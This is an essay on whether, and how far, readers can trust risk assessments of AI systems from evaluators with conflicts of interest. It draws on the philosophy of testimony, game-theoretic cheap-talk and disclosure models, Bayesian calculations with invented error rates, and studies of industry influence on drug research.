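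Evidentialism, as Feldman and Conee define it, makes justification depend on all of the believer's evidence, and the engineer's evidence now includes what she knows about bonuses. An evidentialist might object that the bonus is not evidence about the system, so the trials support her conclusion as strongly as before. But the engineer can only assess what the trials support by using her own judgement, which is in doubt. Some philosophers do hold that a person who has assessed her evidence correctly may ignore doubts about whether she did, but this would also let the pilot trust her arithmetic as long as it happened to be right.

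Reliabilists see the case differently. Two hypothetical engineers, Ann and Ruth, have identical logs and bonuses. The bonus had no effect on Ann, who would have reported danger if the trials had shown it. Ruth would have found a way to call the system safe whatever the trials had shown. Neither notices anything odd about her own reasoning. For a reliabilist, Ann's belief is justified and Ruth's isn't. Evidentialists can reach a similar result, since Feldman and Conee count a belief as well-founded only if the person holds it on the basis of her evidence, and Ruth doesn't.

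On the evidentialist account, Ann should become less confident when she reads about the forensic experts, even though the bonus never affected her. On the simplest reliabilist account, her justification is unchanged, because reading about them doesn't alter how reliably she formed her belief. Goldman's 1979 paper narrows this difference by adding a condition: a belief isn't justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up. Ann could ask a colleague who has no bonus to score the transcripts without seeing her scores. Her belief remains justified if the colleague would have agreed with her, but it may not be if the colleague would have disagreed.

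So an expert with a stake can be justified on either theory. But neither Ann nor Ruth can tell by introspection which of the two she is, and both would have good reason to call in the colleague.

### Forming a belief and passing it on

The bonus could affect what the engineer reports as well as what she believes. Müller separates these two problems in his account of epistemic conflicts of interest. He holds that people whom others rely on for information ought to form true beliefs reliably and share them, and that a secondary interest can interfere with either. An engineer who knows the system is dangerous but reports that it is safe still has a justified belief. Müller also gives the example of whistleblowers, whose jobs forbid them to share what they know. Similarly, an evaluator whose contract lets the company block publication may have a well-justified belief that nobody outside the company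 ever hears about.

Müller divides the conflicts that affect how people form beliefs into two kinds. In a content conflict, someone has an interest in holding a particular belief, as the engineer does. In a process conflict, someone wants to get the answer right but has an interest in spending less effort on it than they should. Müller's example is a busy clinic whose doctors see so many patients that they use rules of thumb. The Gujarat auditors who wrote down a figure just under the limit may have had both kinds of conflict.

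A flat fee doesn't remove a process conflict. An evaluator who earns the same however much she tests is better off, at least in the short run, if she tests less. This is true whether the developer, a charity or a government pays her, so independence from the interested party doesn't solve the problem. Superficial tests are likely to miss dangers, so for anyone relying on her report, the result could be the same as if she had been biased.

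Müller describes these problems and says he is not arguing for what people ought to do when their interests conflict with the truth. A separate debate over testimony concerns what a listener should believe.

### Trust by default, or trust with reasons

The reader of the outside evaluator's report has little to go on except the evaluator's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls this the Vulnerability Problem: what reason does a hearer have to believe speakers, who can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly?

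Elizabeth Fricker argues in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that a hearer needs evidence that the speaker is trustworthy. He has to be in a position to judge that this speaker is sincere and competent about this subject, but he doesn't have to show that testimony in general is reliable, which might be impossible. Egeland contrasts Fricker with philosophers who only require reasons to think the speaker trustworthy in general. The difference matters for conflicts of interest because an evaluator's good reputation from years of work for universities supports her general trustworthiness but doesn't show how she behaves when a developer controls her next contract.

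Fricker's opponents think people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Tyler Burge defends this view in *Content Preservation* (1993), and it goes back at least to Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century. Its supporters point out that people know many things, such as their own dates of birth, only because someone told them, and that most could give little evidence for trusting the source. The usual objection is that default trust makes people gullible. Patrizio replies in *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals* (2024) that this objection gives too much weight to avoiding false beliefs and too little to gaining true ones. A person who believes others by default will accept some falsehoods, but also many truths that a warier person would miss.

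The dispute between Burge and Fricker matters less once the reader knows who paid for the tests. On Burge's view, the conflict of interest may be a reason not to take the evaluator at her word, in which case the reader needs a positive reason to believe her. On Fricker's view, the reader always needs such a reason, and the conflict makes it harder to find. Either way, he has to look at her methods, her record and the terms of her contract.

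The sides still disagree in two cases. In the first, the reader doesn't know who paid for the report and had no reason to check. Burge would let him believe it, and Fricker would not. In the second, he learns of the conflict and then learns that it doesn't matter, perhaps because the evaluator is retiring and will never want another contract. Burge would again let him believe the report by default, but Fricker would say he has only lost a reason for distrust and still needs evidence that the evaluator is reliable.

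Other philosophers think both sides miss what is special about being told something. *A paradigm-based explanation of trust* describes their view that when a speaker tells a listener something, she takes responsibility for his believing it, which can make it rational for him to believe her. That seems right for promises between friends, but it helps less with the evaluator, who may be willing to take responsibility for her verdict and still be biased without knowing it.

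### What a lay reader can find out

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* recommends a similar list to policy makers, because people who can't assess a claim themselves may still be able to judge which expert to believe.

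The evaluator's arguments are of little help to the reader because they depend on technical claims he can't assess, such as whether her prompts were good enough to draw out the information the system could provide. Goldman suggests that a novice can still learn something from how experts debate, for instance from whether one of them has an answer to every objection. But some people debate well and are still wrong, and often there is no debate to watch because only one evaluator has had access to the system.

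Agreement among experts may add little if they don't form their views independently. Goldman gives the example of followers who would believe whatever their guru told them. However many there are, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. Evaluators who all use the same public test questions are in a similar position, and a developer that picks its evaluators can pick ones who will agree. Credentials have the same weakness, since the people who award them may share the expert's methods or funders.

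Interests are especially useful evidence because readers can often discover them without technical knowledge, for example from a line at the foot of a report naming the funder. But readers see only disclosed interests, and they can't tell from the funding line how much difference the money made. Comparing two experts' interests helps if only one has a motive to mislead, but not if both do or if the whole field has the same bias.

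Goldman is most hopeful about track records as evidence. A layman who doesn't know how an astronomer predicts an eclipse can still check whether it happens. This works badly for rare disasters. A reader would have to see an evaluator catch about 300 dangerous systems in a row to rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that she misses one in a hundred, and no evaluator has such a record.

In some fields the five sources do work together. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can assess the scientific consensus on global warming. That seems plausible for climate science, where thousands of researchers work for different employers in many countries. A reader with one report on an unreleased AI system has much less evidence. Even on global warming, Anderson notes, surveys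 in the United States found a gap between public opinion and the consensus, so people don't always use the evidence available to them.

### When the speaker gains from the hearer's mistake

Goldman lists interests as one of five factors. McBrayer (2024), in *Caveat Auditor*, thinks they matter more than expertise does. His title means "let the hearer beware" and adapts the rule that buyers shouldn't take the word of sellers. His favourite example is a used car salesman, who makes money when a customer thinks a bad car is good. Knowing a lot about cars makes the salesman better at deceiving people rather than more believable.

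*Epistemic Autonomy, Trust, and Conflicts of Interest* (Brecka, 2024) describes McBrayer's view that a hearer has a defeater for believing a speaker if he believes that her interests conflict with his goal of finding the truth, even if they don't. He should trust her more if her incentives match his goals and less if they conflict. People already seem to do something like this. In the experiments reported in *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025), participants discounted financial, property and medical advice from selfish speakers who would profit by manipulating them. When speaker and listener shared the payoff, incentives increased trust.

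The evaluator's incentives are quite different from the salesman's, however. McBrayer distinguishes an incentive to make a hearer believe something from an incentive to say it whether or not anyone believes it. The salesman has the first because he needs the customer to believe him. The company needs the reader to believe the report, but the evaluator may only need the company to see that she wrote a favourable one. She might also dread having passed a system that later helped someone kill people. If the system is safe, an honest report serves her interests as well as the reader's. Her incentives conflict with the truth only if the system is dangerous, and the reader doesn't know whether it is.

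A reader can also trust an evaluator less without losing justification for believing him. Brecka separates a modest reading of McBrayer, on which a conflict can be one reason among others to trust a speaker less, from a strong reading, on which it always requires the hearer to trust the speaker less. He thinks McBrayer holds something closer to the modest version. But even the strong version only requires less trust, so a reader who began with excellent grounds for believing the evaluator could still be justified in believing him.

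Brecka himself suggests that a hearer must lower his trust because of a conflict of interest if and only if he is in a position to know about it. Merely believing there is one isn't enough. In his example, a man in a car lot wears the staff's hat and shirt, calls himself "something of a salesman" and praises a car's brakes, but he doesn't work there and gains nothing. Brecka thinks that a customer who distrusts him because he seems to have a conflict of interest makes an excusable mistake. In another case, the man is a salesman and the signs are obvious, but the customer is too charitable to notice them. This customer ought to trust the man less and has no excuse for failing to.

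The verdict on the charitable customer seems right, and he resembles the reader who skips the funding statement. The verdict on the man in the hat is harder to accept. Misleading evidence is still evidence, so an evidentialist would say the customer did exactly what his evidence required. Brecka partly allows for this, since he accepts that the same evidence might require less trust on another ground, for example by suggesting that the man is a liar. On either view, the practical advice for someone reading a risk assessment is nearly the same, namely to look for a conflict of interest but not to invent one.

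### When everyone who knows has a stake

McBrayer's customer can get a second opinion from a mechanic who isn't selling anything, but sometimes no disinterested expert is available. Guerrero's *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries* (2021) considers people who know far more than others about a subject and also have distinctive interests or values concerning it. Their knowledge is a reason to include them in a decision, but their interests are a reason to leave them out. Guerrero says the problem is most acute when everyone with the relevant expertise has a stake and all their interests point the same way. Ignoring experts with a stake would then leave the public with no expert to consult.

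His paper is about whether such people should serve on juries, but his examples apply more widely. One is a lung specialist, Doctor Brantley, who campaigned for tighter regulation of cigarettes after years of treating patients with lung cancer. Another, Ginny Morgan, works on the safety of genetically modified crops for a company that develops them, and came to believe that critics had been unfair to the crops. Guerrero calls an interest narrow if it concerns a person's own wealth or health, or that of family and close friends, and broad if it concerns what is good for others. He focuses mainly on experts whose interests are at least partly broad, and he admits that people can deceive themselves about which kind they have.

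Guerrero also distinguishes people who learn about a subject because they already care about it from people who, like Brantley, come to care because of what they have learned. If Brantley campaigns against smoking because of her evidence that it kills people, then distrusting her for campaigning treats an effect of her evidence as a reason to doubt it. Her later opinions might still be biased, since campaigners have reputations to protect. Guerrero classes Morgan with Brantley, but Morgan is harder to judge because she also draws a salary from the company, and a listener can't easily tell whether she would hold the same views without the salary.

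### A game between speaker and hearer

The theories so far imply that a listener should trust interested experts less, but give little idea of what he may then believe. *Testimonial justification under epistemic conflict of interest* (2024), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, uses game theory to give a graded answer. In its example, a climate scientist has good reasons to believe that two degrees of warming would lower global GDP by 10 percentage points. A listener who knows that the scientist's goals differ from his own is typically justified in believing a figure close to 10, but not 10 itself. His belief will always be less accurate than the scientist's, but the smaller the conflict between their goals, the closer it will be to hers on average.

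It may seem odd that a hearer could learn something from an interested speaker but not everything she knows. The classic model of how this happens is the "cheap talk" game that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, so called because messages cost nothing to send and nobody can verify them. The simplest version has two players, who can be the evaluator and the reader. The evaluator knows how dangerous the system is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reader knows only that every level *d* is equally likely. She sends a message and he settles on an estimate *e*. Their payoffs are:

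- Reader: −(*e* − *d*)²
- Evaluator: −(*e* − (*d* − *b*))²

The reader does best when his estimate is exactly right, but the evaluator does best when that estimate is too low by *b*. The amount *b* measures the conflict of interest, and both know its value.

Suppose *b* is 0.1. If the reader believed whatever number the expert gave, she would report 0.1 less than the truth. He would expect this and add 0.1, so she would take off more, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't be part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

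Vague reports can still be informative. Suppose the expert says "low" when the danger is below 0.7 and "high" when it is above. The reader then estimates the danger as the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.7, she would like him to believe 0.6, which is equally far from both estimates, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. She prefers "low" below that level and "high" above it. Neither of them can do better by changing strategy, and the reader's typical error falls from about 0.29 to 0.18.

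More generally, an equilibrium with *N* different messages exists if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. This allows up to five messages when *b* is 0.02, but only one when *b* is 0.25 or more, in which case the reader learns nothing from the report.

The result depends heavily on what the evaluator wants. In this game, she wants the reader to be slightly wrong but not badly wrong. If, like the used car salesman, she wanted him to think the danger was as low as possible whatever the truth, she would always choose the most reassuring message, and he could learn nothing from it. The hope in the *Synthese* paper is therefore more realistic when the evaluator has something to lose from a bad mistake.

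Even with a small conflict, nothing guarantees that the players will reach the most informative equilibrium. *Strategic communication of narratives* (2024) studies a related game and proves that if there is an equilibrium in which the receiver can respond in *N* different ways, there is also one for every smaller number, down to a single response, where the receiver ignores the sender. Other versions of the game give worse results. *A game-theoretical and experimental approach to expert-based knowledge*, a 2021 doctoral thesis, finds that when scientific models disagree too much, an expert can't convey that the truth lies among the most pessimistic ones. In the thesis's model of countries or firms that each gain by emitting greenhouse gases, the expert's word alone conveys nothing. Colo and Pommey (2026), in *Communication Failure*, suggest that such strategic obstacles might explain why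 years of reports on climate risks have not made people more concerned.

The reader also needs some way to know that "low" means anything below 0.7. In the *Synthese* paper, players reach the equilibrium that justifies the hearer's belief only in the long run. That works for weather forecasts, which listeners can compare with the weather every day, but not for a verdict on a one-off catastrophic risk. If the evaluator says "low" and nothing terrible happens, the system may have been safe, or it may have been dangerous and nobody misused it. If something terrible does happen, the reader learns from it only after people have died. The conflict may also be larger than in the cases the reader learned from, because a developer has more to lose from a bad verdict on its most important product.

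Repetition isn't always enough either. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) ran a game in which reporters wanted to look well informed and the people judging them saw the truth afterwards. Misreporting was common even when honesty could have been an equilibrium, and the judges had difficulty learning the reporters' strategies.

A defender could answer that the model's long run can apply to a profession even if it can't apply to a single verdict. The *Synthese* paper treats scientific norms as the practical form of its equilibrium, and a scientist who has absorbed those norms in ordinary work may follow them in an extraordinary case. This answer has some merit, because evaluators make many small claims that others can check, such as how many test questions a system will answer correctly, and a reader could learn from these how the evaluators use their words. But that would justify trusting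 their verdict on a catastrophic risk only if they reach it by similar methods and under similar incentives. The model establishes that a conflict of interest doesn't always make testimony worthless, but it gives much weaker support to believing any one report that a catastrophe won't happen.

*Assertions* (2024) discusses the philosopher Mitchell Green's comparison of assertions to the costly signals that some animals use, which are honest because they are hard to fake. If an evaluator would lose her career over a false report, her word is better evidence than it would be in Crawford and Sobel's game. But the penalty has to be likely as well as severe, and if she is assessing the risk of a rare disaster, there may be little chance that anyone finds her out.

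### Is it an ad hominem?

Some scientists think it is wrong to discount an expert's judgement at all because of her interests. In *Conflict of Interest: The New McCarthyism in Science* (1993), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that readers should judge scientific work on its merits, and that looking at who paid for it invites them to judge the author instead. That would be an ad hominem argument, which attacks the person without addressing what she said.

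Rothman is right about arguments that readers can check. If a casino hires a mathematician to prove something about the odds in a card game, her fee doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, and anyone who can follow the proof can ignore who she is.

Reports differ from arguments because the reader has to take somebody's word for them. When the evaluator writes that she tried 400 ways of getting dangerous instructions out of the system and none worked, the reader has no argument to inspect and believes it because she said so. That reason is weaker if she would have said so even if some had worked. Discounting her report isn't a fallacy as long as he doesn't conclude that the system is dangerous.

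Most scientific papers contain some material that readers can check and some that they must take on trust. A statistician can check whether the conclusions of a drug trial follow from its data, but she has to trust that the company didn't leave other trials unpublished. So a reader who follows Rothman's advice and looks only at the merits can still be misled. Authors' interests matter less as they make more material available for checking.

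Accusations of conflict are also open to abuse. *Pseudoexpertise* points out that people who pose as experts can easily boast of their independence, because neither companies nor governments have any reason to fund them. During the debate over hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19, the French microbiologist Didier Raoult often mentioned his opponents' financial ties to drug companies. He published a manuscript reporting a perfect correlation between doctors' conflicts of interest with Gilead Sciences and their opposition to the drug. The ties may well have been a reason to read those doctors' opinions with some care, but they had no bearing on the results of clinical trials that other people had run, and they did not show that hydroxychloroquine worked.

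Distrusting an expert because of her stake also raises a moral worry. Brecka quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that it is an insult, and may be an injury, not to be believed. An honest evaluator might fairly feel wronged if readers distrust her because of her contract, particularly if they never looked at her methods. But a reader can discount her report without accusing her of lying, since honest people can be biased.

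## How much should a report from an interested source change our beliefs?

A reader who trusts a report less because of who paid for it needs some idea of how much less to trust it. He can calculate this using probability theory if he knows how often the evaluator clears safe systems and how often she clears dangerous ones. The examples below use invented error rates to show how the calculation works.

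### What a clearance is worth

Suppose 10% of new AI systems are dangerous. A reader who knows nothing else about a particular system starts with a 10% probability that it is dangerous. An independent evaluator clears 90% of safe systems and 20% of dangerous ones. A conflicted evaluator, who wants the company's next contract, clears 97% of safe systems and 60% of dangerous ones.

Out of 1,000 systems, 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. The independent evaluator clears 810 of the safe ones and 20 of the dangerous ones, so 20 of her 830 clearances (2.4%) are wrong. The conflicted evaluator clears 873 safe systems and 60 dangerous ones, so 60 of her 933 clearances (6.4%) are wrong.

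This is an application of Bayes' rule, the theorem that gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. For a clearance from the independent evaluator:

P(dangerous | cleared) = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 = 2.4%

| Evaluator | Clears safe systems | Clears dangerous systems | Probability of danger after a clearance | After an adverse report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
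| Independent | 90% | 20% | 2.4% | 47% |
| Conflicted | 97% | 60% | 6.4% | 60% |

The likelihood ratio of a report is how probable the report is if the system is dangerous, divided by how probable it is if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 means the report carries no information. A clearance from the independent evaluator has a ratio of 0.22 (0.2/0.9), and one from the conflicted evaluator has a ratio of 0.62 (0.6/0.97). Multiplying the prior odds of danger by the ratio gives the odds after the report, so people who start with different opinions can still agree about how strong the report is. A reader who began with a 50% probability of danger would end at 18% after the independent clearance and at 38% after the conflicted one.

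On these numbers, the conflicted evaluator's clearance is still evidence, though weak. That seems to count against the condition view, on which the reader should set the clearance aside. A defender of that view could reply that the reader in this example knows the evaluator's error rates, which real readers seldom do, and so has grounds that don't depend on her word.

### Findings against interest

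A report of danger from the conflicted evaluator is stronger evidence than one from the independent evaluator. The independent evaluator flags 80 of the 100 dangerous systems and 90 of the 900 safe ones, so 47% of the systems she flags are dangerous (80/170). The conflicted evaluator flags 40 dangerous systems and 27 safe ones, so 60% of the systems she flags are dangerous (40/67). The conflicted evaluator has a motive to explain away weak signs of danger, so when she reports danger, the signs were probably strong.

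A finding against interest carries extra weight only if the interest suppresses weak findings more than strong ones. In this example, the conflict halves the share of dangerous systems she flags, from 80% to 40%, but cuts her false alarms by more than two-thirds, from 10% to 3%. If she instead tested exactly as the independent evaluator does and then tossed a coin to decide whether to suppress each adverse finding, she would flag 40% of dangerous systems and 5% of safe ones. A warning from her would then put the probability of danger at 47%, the same as a warning from the independent evaluator.

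The reader also has to know which conclusion the interest favours. An evaluator known for warning about AI may gain from issuing another warning. A company might even welcome a report that its system is dangerous, if customers take the danger as proof that the system is capable.

Suppose the reader doesn't know which way the evaluator leans. He thinks she is equally likely to lean towards clearing systems, at the conflicted rates above, or equally far towards alarm, flagging 97% of dangerous systems and 60% of safe ones. After an adverse report from her, the probability of danger is 19%, compared with 60% if he knew she leaned towards clearing systems and 15% if he knew she leaned towards alarm. If she leaned towards alarm, a clearance would be the finding against interest, and the probability of danger after it would be less than 1%.

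### One clearance from five honest evaluators

Readers can also be misled when every evaluator is honest. Suppose the company can try up to five independent evaluators, whose errors are statistically independent, and publish one clearance without mentioning the other evaluations.

A dangerous system gets no clearance only if all five evaluators flag it, which happens 33% of the time (0.8⁵). So 67 of the 100 dangerous systems get at least one clearance, as do nearly all of the 900 safe ones. A system with a published clearance therefore has about a 7% chance of being dangerous (67/967). This is slightly higher than the chance after a clearance from one conflicted evaluator whose report the reader would have seen whatever it concluded.

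| Evaluators the company can try | Probability of danger after one published clearance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 9.0% |

If a company tries enough evaluators and publishes only a favourable report, almost every system gets a clearance, and readers learn almost nothing from seeing one. They need to know how many other evaluators the company tried. Checking the published evaluator's honesty, methods and finances wouldn't help, because there is nothing wrong with them.

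The result depends on the evaluators making different mistakes. If all five used the same test questions and always made the same mistakes, the company would gain nothing by trying more of them, and the figure would stay at 2.4%.

A company that already knows how strict its evaluators are can choose a lenient one without trying five. Some honest evaluators require a lot of evidence before they call a system dangerous. One of them might clear 97% of safe systems and 60% of dangerous ones without wanting anything from the company, and her clearance would be no stronger evidence of safety than the conflicted evaluator's.

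### Passing on only the convenient results

The tobacco industry used a similar kind of selection. In 1954 a research committee set up by the industry sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers that promoted the studies favourable to cigarettes, including some the industry had nothing to do with. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to find out whether this tactic could work by itself. The model runs as follows:

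1. Scientists compare treatment A, which they know works half the time, with treatment B. B is in fact slightly better and works, for example, 55% of the time, but they don't know whether it is better or worse than A.
2. In each round, every scientist gives the treatment she currently favours to a number of patients, say ten. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with.
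3. Policy makers run no trials. They start out doubting B and update on the results of the scientists they listen to.
4. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and passes on to the policy makers only those that favour A.

The propagandist has plenty of material, even though nobody fakes or hides a result. By chance, about 26% of ten-patient trials of B have fewer than five successes. If 20 scientists are testing B, about five will get such a result in each round. In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain that B was better while the policy makers became almost certain it was worse.

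Policy makers were harder to mislead when they listened to more scientists, when B's advantage was larger, and when each trial had more patients. About 13% of trials with 100 patients would wrongly favour A, compared with fewer than 0.1% of trials with 1,000 patients. Adding scientists did not generally help policy makers who still listened to the same number, because the extra trials gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

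In a second version, the propagandist properly conducts its own trials but publishes only those that favour A. It does best by making each trial as small as possible. If it can afford 1,000 patients and runs a separate trial on each, it will have about 450 failures of B to publish. If it puts them all in one trial, the result will almost certainly favour B and it will have nothing to publish.

Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but much more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything. So selection can do some harm even when the person selecting has no stake in the answer.

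The policy makers in the model mistakenly treat the propagandist's results like any others, and they count a result twice when it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but left the model's results broadly similar. Weatherall and colleagues describe the policy makers as rational because they update on all the evidence available to them. But if the policy makers know that somebody picked the results for being unfavourable to B, that is evidence too. A reader who takes into account that the company could try five evaluators ends at 7%, not 2.4%. Weatherall and colleagues recognise that policy makers might make this kind of adjustment but leave it to future work. Their model therefore shows how selection affects people who don't know about it or who ignore it.

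### Funding researchers who already agree

An interested party can also influence which results exist. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats often come before heart attacks, and some cardiologists thought suppressing them would prevent the attacks. A group at Harvard around Bernard Lown was cautious and wanted to count deaths among patients, which would take years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

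Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure. Those researchers published many papers, became influential and advised the American drug regulator, and their measure became the standard. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large randomised trial eventually showed that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs caused at least tens of thousands of deaths.

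According to Holman and Bruner, Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with the industry. Anyone who asked whether the industry's money had changed his mind would have found that it hadn't, and might have wrongly concluded that the money had done no harm.

In their model, 20 researchers compare a drug with no treatment. The drug is worse, with a success rate of 45% against 50% without it. The researchers measure success in different ways, so the drug looks better than it is to some and worse to others. Sometimes one leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of somebody already in the field, most likely somebody productive. The company pays for extra trials by any researcher whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. The money doesn't affect what anyone believes about their own results.

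Even modest funding significantly reduced the chance that the researchers would settle on the better option, and more funding reduced it further. Funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company then had no way to select among them. But a wide variety of methods could also lead the researchers to the worse option without any industry money, so the company isn't responsible for every wrong consensus in the model.

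Holman and Bruner then added a public funder to their model. The funder rewarded the most productive researchers, which made the problem worse because the company's money had made the researchers it favoured productive. The problem eased when the public funder ignored company-funded work in judging productivity. But *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) points out that the funder would need to know which work companies had paid for, and that researchers' disclosures are often flawed.

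Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also think it is unrealistic to assume that the company knows from the start which researchers' methods suit it. In their own model, the company has to learn this from the researchers' results, and it can still push the community to the wrong conclusion. Adding a second funder that gave out money at random seemed to counteract this effect.

Regulators might also limit selection by prescribing how everyone must test. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for bringing drugs to market restrict the industry's influence on research by reducing the variety of methods. But if the prescribed test misses a danger, all the researchers who use it will miss that danger too.

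### What readers can infer from vague words and silence

The calculations so far treat the error rates as given. Economists have also studied what a reader can infer if he knows the speaker's goals and considers what she would choose to tell him. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theories of such communication into two groups, by whether the reader can verify what the speaker says.

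Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses a cheap talk game, in which the recipient of a report cannot verify its claims. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, the better-informed party divides the possible states of the world into ranges and in effect reports only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (2021) identifies incorrect statements in one of the proofs and replaces that proof, but the theorem stands.

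The ranges become coarser as the two sides' interests diverge. In the version of the game where the evaluator wants the reader's estimate to be too low by *b*, the reader's typical error in the most informative equilibrium is about 0.08 when *b* is 0.02, 0.13 when it is 0.05, and 0.18 when it is 0.1.

The ranges also differ in width. When *b* is 0.02, the most reassuring of the evaluator's five messages covers danger levels from 0 to 0.36, while the most alarming covers only 0.96 to 1. If she is inclined to play danger down, the reader can infer the level of danger much more precisely from her warnings than from her reassurances.

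Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) studies claims that readers can verify. In its "persuasion game", a salesman has several pieces of data about his product. He can withhold any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law forbids false advertising. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision, even if the product is bad.

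Suppose ten companies have systems with verified danger scores of 1 to 10, one company for each score. If none of them publishes its score, readers will assume that each system scores 5.5, the average, so companies with scores of 1 to 5 gain by publishing. The companies that are still silent now average 8, so those with 6 and 7 publish too. That raises the average of the rest to 9, and the process continues until only the company with a score of 10 is silent and readers can infer its score.

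Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman then shows him the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item he has seen. Applied to the five evaluators, this means that the same published clearance can support very different conclusions:

- If the company commissioned only one report and would have published it whatever it said, the probability of danger is 2.4%.
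- If it commissioned five but could show readers only one, the probability is 7%.
- If it commissioned five, could have published them all, and chose to publish one, the reader should assume that the other four were adverse. The probability of danger is then 99%.

To interpret an interested source's silence, the reader has to know whether the source is withholding something or has nothing to report. Milgrom's result on full disclosure assumes that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something, which Milgrom himself calls an extreme assumption about what the buyer can verify. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers sellers whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad product can then say nothing, and buyers can't tell him from a seller who has nothing to report.

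Suppose every company commissions one independent evaluation and publishes it only if it clears the system. If a company publishes nothing, its evaluation must have been adverse, and the probability that its system is dangerous is 47%. But if half of all companies never commission an evaluation, regardless of how dangerous their systems are, that probability is only 15%.

Silence from an interested source can even be good news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that firms make fewer favourable announcements when they risk being sued for concealing unfavourable information. Harbaugh and To (2005), in *False Modesty*, show that when both sides have private information, announcing good news can make a person look bad, because people whose news barely counts as good have the most reason to announce it.

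Milgrom's result also assumes that disclosure has no drawbacks of its own. A company that has tested whether its system helps people make biological weapons has a good reason not to publish the transcripts, even if they are reassuring, so readers can't conclude much from their absence. Readers may also be unable to verify the most important claims, such as that the evaluator tried hard to make the system fail, and the cheap talk game is a better model for these claims.

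### Learning whom to distrust

A reader who gets many reports might learn from experience how far to trust each source. Holman and Bruner examined this possibility in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (2015). Their example is DES, a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. By 1954 four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and in the largest it increased miscarriages. Doctors still wrote roughly 100,000 prescriptions a year in the 1960s, which Holman and Bruner attribute mainly to the drug companies' marketing.

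In the model, doctors choose between two drugs, record how their patients do, and share their results with the doctors they are connected to. A company promotes the worse drug and always reports results that make the drug look somewhat better than it is. Unlike the propagandist in the later model, the company never reports results drawn from the true success rate, and no evidence changes what it promotes.

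At first the doctors give the company's results the same weight as anyone else's. If they all correctly prefer the better drug, they stop using the worse one, so all new data about it come from the company, and eventually some of them switch to it. Their own patients then provide unbiased data showing that it is worse, and they may switch back, but once nobody is using it, the company is again the only source of new data about it. The community therefore never settles permanently on the better drug. In one set of simulations, six doctors with few connections used the better drug 42% of the time in the later rounds, compared with 63% when all six shared results with one another.

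Holman and Bruner then let the doctors decide whom to trust. Each doctor compares a source's results with what she would expect given her current beliefs. If the difference is larger than chance would usually produce, she gives that source less weight in future. Otherwise she gives it more. In one comparison, the better drug worked 51% of the time, the worse one worked 50% of the time, and the company overstated its drug's success rate by eight percentage points. Doctors who had to trust every source equally almost never came to prescribe the better drug, while those who could adjust their trust prescribed it 80% of the time.

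The method works best against large biases, because wild exaggeration becomes obvious after a few trials while slight exaggeration may go unnoticed. Some doctors never stopped trusting the company because its earlier results had shaped their beliefs, so its later ones looked normal. A reader who has learned what to expect of AI systems mainly from developers' reports could have the same difficulty noticing exaggeration.

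Doctors in the model also treat their own patients and see who recovers, whereas readers of a risk assessment can't test the system themselves.

### When the reader doesn't know the error rates

The most important number in the first example, and the hardest to find out, was the share of dangerous systems that the conflicted evaluator clears (60%). That figure is plausible, since auditors in Gujarat passed about two-thirds of the readings that were over the legal limit. But those auditors worked in a different field, for very low fees and with hardly anyone checking their work.

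The conclusion depends heavily on this number. Throughout the table, the starting probability of danger is 10% and the evaluator is assumed to clear 97% of safe systems.

| Share of dangerous systems she clears | Probability of danger after a clearance | After an adverse report |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 75% |
| 40% | 4.4% | 69% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 60% |
| 80% | 8.4% | 43% |
| 97% | 10% | 10% |

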